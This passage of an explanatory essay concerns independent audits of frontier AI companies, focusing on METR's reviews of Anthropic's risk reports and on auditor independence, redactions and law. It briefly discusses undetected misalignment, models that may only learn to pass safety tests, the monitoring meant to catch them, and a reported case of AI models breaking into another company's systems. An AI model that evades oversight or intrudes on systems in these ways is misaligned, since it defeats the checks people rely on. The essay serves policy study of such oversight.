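| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
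| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only an AAL-4 audit can rule out significant deception, and no one can perform one yet, so every audit today relies partly on the company's honesty. A review based on a single internal document belongs near the bottom of this scale. METR's new access seems closer to AAL-2, although six people cannot examine everything a large company does.

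Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They argue that an auditor should assess the whole company, because harm can come from a model the company never releases. They also say the auditor should receive model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records, and staff interviews, as far as the audit's scope and assurance level require.

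They suggest that part of the audit team view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share directly. This would protect the secret, but the auditor would depend on another model's summary or analysis of the evidence and would need some way to check it.

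Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on measures the company had picked. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence its conclusions. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one stopped being true. For example, a finding that a model is too weak to do serious damage would lapse when the company trained a stronger one.

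Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one auditor's examination. If a company can hire five auditors in turn and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass rises to 67%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose financial ties and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction.

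### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Brundage and colleagues say the field should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that reduce this dependence, and they look to financial auditing for a model of supervision.

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after it emerged that its accounts had hidden large debts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors of US public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Companies still pay their auditors, but auditors now know that the PCAOB may check their work.

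Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could keep up with the industry, but the government would approve its standards.

Pollution audits provide stronger evidence about payment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories reduced their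 pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself. AI audits also require more judgment than pollution audits, which leaves more room for bias and makes checks harder to design.

A similar fund could work for AI. Companies would pay into it, and someone else would assign the auditors, who would earn the same fee whatever they found. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments settle questions about insurance for AI risks and require audits of the AI systems they buy. Both steps could create audit customers who want to learn about problems before becoming liable for them.

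Social ties matter as well as financial ones. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

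Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

These ties give METR a motive for leniency, but they do not show that it has been lenient. In reviews published in May, October and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but criticized the case for it, sometimes severely. An honest auditor would do this if the risk was low, but so might an auditor who was willing to fault the company's methods but reluctant to call its models dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone, so they need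 to see the evidence behind them.

### What METR made of the risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but it considers the pervasive, unnoticed kind only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

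METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced the new access and did not benefit from it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and says none of them altered its conclusions.

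The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because the argument weakens with every more capable model. If alignment training were the main reason, a more capable model trained in the same way might still be safe.

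Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one, so a low-risk result from those methods provides little evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would produce a low-risk result 90% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was high. After a low-risk result, the outsider's estimate should fall only to about 14%.

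The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for withholding them, their absence gave the public too favorable a picture. METR could at least report the direction of the error, so readers know to trust the monitoring less, but not how much less.

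In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report's argument about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including two sources that did not depend on Anthropic's account of itself: METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

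Anthropic then prepared changes to that report. METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision, and recommends that readers use the review of the original. If an auditor published only a review of the revision, a company could submit a weak argument, fix whatever the auditor noticed, and appear to have been right all along. Readers could not tell how carefully the company assesses risk when nobody is correcting it.

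### More access, fewer published details

METR's better access to Anthropic soon led to a sharper finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on the private report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

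The threshold was connected to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the company's public and private statements. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

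The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that the company itself was unsure whether it had passed the threshold. An auditor who checked only whether the sentence was true would have accepted it, but METR could see the problem because it had the number.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further into the evidence, but the public saw much less. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table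 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about this evidence as well as its honesty.

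The lightweight October review had no redactions, but the far better informed November assessment had many. Some tension between access and disclosure is probably unavoidable, because an auditor who sees more secrets has more to withhold. The extent may depend on the subject, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

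In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, since training may have taught it only to do well on the available tests.

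Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence to test them. If they publish that evidence, outsiders can tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one, and rival companies can try out each other's safety methods. Cotra concedes that perfect openness is impossible. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, it described its methods publicly but did not publish its prompts or code.

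When publishing the full report would do real harm, another reader with the right clearance could check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. A regulator who read a sample of unredacted reports could at least say whether the summaries were fair.

### What the law requires

Legal duties are weaker than these voluntary arrangements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

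The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not itself require an outside evaluator. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories commit to having such models tested by independent outside evaluators that they choose, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

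The act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is an important exception because the company has no say in who examines its model. The Commission may use this power when it chooses, but it does not have to audit every developer regularly.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor leaves largely open how much the auditor will see and whether they can publish. Federal legislation could add duties or remove them. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that contained some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law.

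### The case for keeping auditors out

Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another person to deceive, bribe or hack. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

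An auditor can do much of the work without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run calculations on a model remotely or examine it at the company's site. Anthropic gave the METR team company hardware and a place to work. Such arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but they could also let the company watch what the auditors look at, and employees might clean up material on a subject once they knew the auditors were interested in it. An agreement limiting who can read the auditors' logs would help prevent this.

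Confidentiality also matters, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and faster AI development everywhere might increase the danger that the audit is about. But the company decides which details to keep confidential. It has a commercial interest in secrecy and may also prefer not to publish embarrassing evidence, and an outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell why the company made it. An independent person could rule on disputed redactions, much as a judge can inspect a document privately before deciding whether one side may withhold it.

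Deep audits also take up researchers' time and computing power. A requirement that a large developer can easily meet could keep a small one out of the market, so Brundage and colleagues reserve their higher levels for the companies closest to the leading edge. They would automate checks on things that change quickly, such as software settings, and have people assess things that change slowly, such as whether employees feel able to raise concerns.

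The shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to fix than the cost. People who understand how leading models are trained have often worked at the companies that train them, or know people who work there. Strict rules on social ties and waiting periods would exclude many of the best candidates, but looser ones would leave in place the conflicts Gyges objects to. Few organizations have expertise in all of AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues suggest combining organizations. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

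Adding auditors helps little if they all read the same internal report, because an error or omission in it can mislead all of them. Three organizations would be more useful if one searched the company's systems, another tested the model and the third interviewed staff, and they compared their findings before any of them saw the company's own conclusion.
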